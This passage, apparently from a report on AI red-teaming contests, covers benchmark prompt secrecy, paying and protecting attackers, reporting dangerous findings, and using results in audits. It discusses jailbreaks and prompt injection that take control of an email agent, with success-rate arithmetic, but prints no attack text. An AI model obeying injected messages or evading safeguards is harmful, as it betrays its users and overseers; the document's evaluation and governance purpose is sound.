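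Vendors do catch real mistakes in tests, but a boycott can ruin a lab even if every vendor acts within its rights. AMTSO had a team review one disputed test, and the team concluded that the report would have been more accurate if the lab had followed the draft standard. One of the team's complaints was that the lab had not properly notified every vendor in advance. AMTSO was, however, judging the test by its own rules.

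AI contests can give a group the right to comment without the right to decide. For example, developers could have two weeks to report factual errors, and the organiser could publish their comments with its replies. If a joint body writes the rules, any change could require separate majorities of developers, testers and users, so that a larger group couldn't outvote a smaller one.

### Who may see the prompts in AILuminate

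MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for computer hardware benchmarks, faces a similar problem. Some of its member companies make chatbots, and its AILuminate benchmark tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 categories of harm. Version 1.0 came out in December 2024 with 24,000 English prompts. MLCommons set aside half for practice and kept the other half secret for official tests. It published 1,200 of the practice prompts for anyone to use.

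This arrangement gives developers material to work with while limiting how closely they can tune a model to the official prompts. Those prompts are still not completely secret when a model runs only on its developer's servers.

AILuminate gives five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". In version 1.0, most of these depended on how a chatbot compared with reference models. For example, a chatbot was graded "very good" if it gave less than half as many unsafe answers as the reference. Whoever chooses the reference models therefore helps decide everyone's grade, so members with their own chatbots should not make that choice alone. Grades should also be reported with the benchmark's version number, since changing the prompts or the reference could change a chatbot's grade.

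### Paying and protecting participants

The Arena's prize money averaged about $86 per participant, or 15 cents per attempt. Payments were uneven because prizes reward success and most attempts failed. An entrant who tries 300 good attacks on a strong model without success produces useful evidence but may earn nothing.

WMT, by contrast, paid its annotators regardless of what they found. Kocmi and colleagues report that all received a fair wage for their country. A safety contest could combine the two systems, offering prizes to anyone who succeeds and paying a fixed fee to a panel of skilled attackers who each make a set number of attempts on assigned models.

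Credit matters to people who hope to find work in the field. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of the groups each came from a single person. An organiser should offer such people credit by name, or under a pseudonym if they prefer. MLSEC required winners to publish their methods, which gave the winners recognition and let others learn from their work, but the same rule would be dangerous for an attack that still works on a product people use.

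Participants have only partial legal protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it doesn't apply in other countries. Many AI companies' terms of use also forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a participant could lose an account for doing what the contest requires.

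The organiser therefore needs written permission from every company whose systems the attacks will reach, including any hosting or email provider. The rules should list what entrants may attack and promise that the organiser and sponsors will not take action against an entrant who accidentally exceeds those limits, then stops and reports it. Entrants should know that this promise covers only the companies that signed it.

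People who read harmful material need protection as well. WMT removed explicit content before its translators saw it. Organizers of a red-teaming contest can't remove all such content, but they can warn judges and entrants and let them opt out of categories.

Some findings are too dangerous to submit in the normal way. An entrant might get a model to produce usable instructions for a weapon, or discover an attack that works on a bank's live system. The rules should name a person to contact at any hour, tell the entrant to stop testing, and forbid sharing the details with other entrants. A confidential report should earn at least as much as a public one, or entrants will lose money by being careful. The organiser should also set a date after which the entrant may describe the finding in general terms, so that a sponsor can't suppress it.

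### Using contest results in audits and release decisions

Contest results may soon have a new use in overseeing AI companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* carries a Reuters report that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By then, each company will also form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce how it will introduce internal controls, partly to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

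Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the AI labs' pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The companies will also hire their own auditors, which creates much the same conflict of interest as a sponsored contest.

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* of 2024 advises organisations to analyse red-teaming results further before using them in decisions. In January 2026, NIST's AI centre published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, covering how to choose an objective, run the test and report the results. Neither document sets a score that a model must reach before release, so organisations have plenty of room for judgement.

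| An auditor's question | What a contest can contribute | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders make the model do something forbidden? | One repeatable attack proves that they can | If every attack failed, evidence that skilled people tried hard enough |
| Is the new model safer than the old one? | A comparison, if the same attackers face both | The settings of both models, and whether the developer trained on earlier attacks |
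| Do the company's controls work? | Attacks on the finished product, with its filters and monitoring | Logs that show whether staff noticed the attacks and how quickly they responded |
| How often will customers suffer harm? | Very little | How often real attacks occur and how much damage each could do |

The last question is the hardest because a contest's success rate isn't a rate of harm. Suppose an email agent receives one hostile message a day. At the Arena's lowest success rate, 0.5%, an attacker would take control about once every 200 days, and at the highest, 8.5%, about once every 12 days. But real attackers reuse what works, and if they found a message that succeeds half the time, they would get through about every other day, whichever model the agent used. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real use.

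A contest can give a company a good reason to delay a release, since a single serious attack may be enough, but it gives a much weaker reason to go ahead. The company should decide in advance which results would stop the release and who has the authority to release anyway, because after months of work almost any result can look acceptable.

Auditors should also count the independent sources behind a company's tests rather than the tests themselves. Reflection AI lists seven items under third-party assurance before the release of its Beam model. Four are Gray Swan tests, and one is red teaming that includes the company's own staff. One of the Gray Swan tests was the October contest, and Reflection AI helped pay for its prizes. The tests may all be sound, but if Gray Swan tends to miss a kind of failure, all four could miss it. An auditor could ask for at least one test by people who have no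 other business with the company, and for the results of every contest the model entered, including those the company chose not to publish.
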